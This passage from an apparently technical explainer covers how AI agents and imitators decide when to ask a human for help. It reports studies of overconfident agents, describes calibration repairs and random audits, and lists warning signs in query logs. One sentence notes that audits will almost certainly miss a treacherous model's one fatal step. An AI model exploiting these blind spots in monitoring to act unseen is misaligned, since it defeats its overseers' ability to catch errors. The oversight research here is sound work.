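The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested did badly on both. After each programming task, another agent built on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the probability that it was correct:

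| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. An agent that asked for help only when its confidence was below 70% would have acted alone in most of the cases where it needed help. Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successes as in failures.

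Whether an agent asks at the right time also depends heavily on the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had language models rate from 0 to 1 how incomplete the user's request was. The agent had to ask for clarification when the rating reached a threshold. He ran 100 tasks per setting, in simulated household chores and in online shopping, and removed important details from half of the requests. The table shows, for two of the five models, the share of incomplete requests that the model asked about.

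| Threshold | GPT-5.1, chores | GPT-5.1, shopping | DeepSeek, chores | DeepSeek, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 13% | 98% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 11% | 93% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 7% | 98% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.75, DeepSeek asked about nearly all the incomplete chores and GPT-5.1 about almost none. When the task changed to shopping, the share DeepSeek asked about fell from 98% to 14% at the same threshold. These figures are somewhat noisy, because Matsnev ran each task only once per setting, and DeepSeek's share sometimes rises with the threshold when it should fall. But the differences are still too large to reuse one model's or task's threshold for another without testing it.

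GPT-5.1 was also overconfident about its own actions in all 15 combinations of method and task set, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Asking the models about their uncertainty lowered average success from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate one, apparently because the models diverted effort to assessing whether the request was complete.

Matsnev also found that a combined confidence score can seem to predict failure when it mostly measures the length of the run. On the original household tasks, multiplying the confidence values of all the steps together (and correcting for their number) predicted failure well, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.96. When he replaced the values with random numbers, he still got 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs tended to be long.

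Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong in robots. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran 500 simulated trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen movement. In the combinations they tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. They explain that a model may still have high confidence in its next movement after a failure the robot can't undo. Confidence in the next movement is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help late in a task.

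These tests used the kinds of task on which the robots had trained. Zollo and Zemel note that calibration remains difficult when conditions change. Huang and colleagues tested their coin-flip score on altered versions of the same tasks. The score stayed useful after they recalibrated it on each version, but a few confident failures remained when the lighting or the meaning of the task changed. Recalibration also requires labelled runs, which a robot does not have when it first encounters new lighting.

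### Repairs and what they leave broken

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. The designer chooses T to fit answers the network didn't see in training. With two options and T = 2, a stated 99% becomes 91%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns each stated confidence into a more accurate one. Both methods need only a small set of labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

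Recalibration methods such as Platt scaling correct the scores without adding information. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01, but it keeps scores in the same order, so the AUROC was still 0.58. The rescaled scores accurately reflect the agent's overall success rate of about a third, but they barely distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Under the cost rule, the agent would ask about nearly every task or nearly none. If the designer instead sets the threshold at a percentile to fit a budget, the agent asks at the same steps with or without Platt scaling.

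Conformal prediction compensates for a bad uncertainty score by making the imitator more cautious, so it asks more often. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the model that checks their robot's actions on 80 scenarios, aiming to include the right option 85% of the time. The model's raw probabilities were so overconfident that the method had to keep many options open, and the robot asked too often. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the query rate rose to nearly 100%. They got better results by having it list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning was, then judge the options under each meaning. For "my dominant-hand side", it had to consider both left-handed and right-handed users. They also recalibrate whenever the robot's policy changes, because the old calibration applies only to the old policy.

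The designer can correct for overcounted evidence by counting each answer 1/λ times, which cancels the error exactly if λ is known. In the robot example, this means counting one decision per second instead of 30 frames. The designer can instead lower α to (δw)^λ, which is 10⁻⁸ rather than 10⁻⁴ for δ = 1%, w = 0.01 and λ = 2. If the evidence wasn't overcounted, either correction roughly doubles the queries in the two-model example. Neither correction helps if an ensemble lacks the right behaviour or a collection lacks the true model.

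The imitator's own queries are a biased sample for recalibration, even though the answers are already available. Suppose the imitator makes 10,000 decisions, asks about 200 of them and would have been wrong on 60 of those. It acts alone on the other 9,800 and is wrong on 98. The error rate is 30% on the queried steps, but about 1.6% over all decisions and 1% on the steps the imitator takes alone.

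If the imitator asks at random and records the probability each time, the designer can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from unlikely queries, as Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz do, though a single surprising answer can then change the estimate a lot. The designer can't make this correction with a fixed threshold, because steps below it had no chance of producing an answer. Extrapolating from the steps above the threshold is guesswork and would miss the imitator's confident mistakes.

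*Physical AI* (2026) describes HG-DAgger, which instead learns an uncertainty threshold from human takeovers. An expert watches the robot and takes over when it struggles. This requires the expert to watch all the time, and it does not improve the underlying uncertainty score.

### Auditing steps that the imitator would take alone

A random audit is a query on a step where the imitator would otherwise have acted alone. The imitator first records the action it would have taken, and the demonstrator then chooses without seeing it. Queries from a random query floor can serve as audits if the system keeps this record.

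Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, so any mismatch is an error. If the imitator's true error rate is p, the chance of no mismatches in 1,000 independent audits is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. So if 1,000 audits find no mismatches, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of audits.

| Mismatches in 1,000 audits | Upper limit on the error rate |
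|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1.1% |

At 10,000 decisions a day, an error rate limit of 0.3% still allows 30 errors a day. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 audits that find no errors. If the imitator audits 1% of its steps, even the first 1,000 audits take 100,000 steps, in which it could make about 300 errors.

The limit describes the average over the audited period, so it can hide a small group of situations in which the imitator is usually wrong. It doesn't apply after the imitator is retrained or the work changes. Audits, like the random query floor, will almost certainly miss a treacherous model's one fatal step.

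Counting mismatches doesn't work when the demonstrator is partly random, because a worse imitator can have fewer mismatches than a perfect one. If the demonstrator picks A two times in three, a perfect imitator, which also picks A two times in three, will differ from it on 44% of the audits. An imitator that always picks A will differ on only 33%.

The auditor has to compare predicted probabilities with what the demonstrator does. The log score is a suitable measure. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's actual choice, so lower is better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected result. For this demonstrator, a prediction of 2/3 scores 0.92 bits on average. Always predicting one half scores 1 bit, and predicting A with certainty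 gives an infinite score once the demonstrator picks B.

The auditor usually doesn't know the true probabilities, but can check whether the imitator's score matches the one it would get if its predictions were right. An imitator that gives A a probability of 2/3 should score about 0.92 bits on average. If the demonstrator really picks A half the time, the average will be about 1.08 bits. After 100 audits, chance variation in the average is only about 0.05 bits, so the difference will usually be clear. The auditor should run this check separately for each kind of situation, because an imitator that always predicts 2/3 can pass the overall test even if the demonstrator always picks A for two clients and never for the third.

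Several people's answers to one question give only a rough estimate of the true probabilities. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared language models with three annotators, who judged in 156 scenarios whether an AI agent should act, ask first or do something else, and it cautions that three people's votes are not a population probability. Every model scored worse where the annotators split two to one than where they agreed, and a more structured prompt didn't improve the models' calibration. Decisions on which reasonable people differ are therefore good candidates for extra audits.

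### Warning signs in a query log

For each step, the log should record the situation, the imitator's predicted probabilities, its uncertainty score, the chance of a query and, where there was one, the answer. Several patterns in it deserve attention:

- **Queries fade much faster than the simulation predicted.** If the simulation needed 60 queries to settle a question and the imitator needed 30, it may be counting evidence twice.
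- **The query rate stays flat when the work changes.** New clients, new lighting or a new type of task should raise it. If it doesn't, the members of the ensemble probably agree for no good reason.
- **The demonstrator often does what the imitator thought nearly impossible.** Actions with a predicted probability of 1% should turn up in about 1% of the answers. If they turn up in 5%, the imitator is overconfident.
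- **Audits find as many errors at low scores as at high ones.** The score then has little to do with error, and no threshold on it will work.
- **The same question keeps coming back.** The imitator may be counting evidence too little, or its score may be measuring the demonstrator's own randomness.
- **A discarded model keeps returning to the top set.** Either the demonstrator has changed or none of the models fits.
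- **Nearly all the scores are the same.** Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave its agent an average success chance of 99% in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, which left almost no room for a threshold to separate hard tasks from easy ones.
- **People step in when the imitator hasn't asked.** Each such takeover is evidence about steps below the line, and it should go into the log even if the imitator's action turned out to be harmless.
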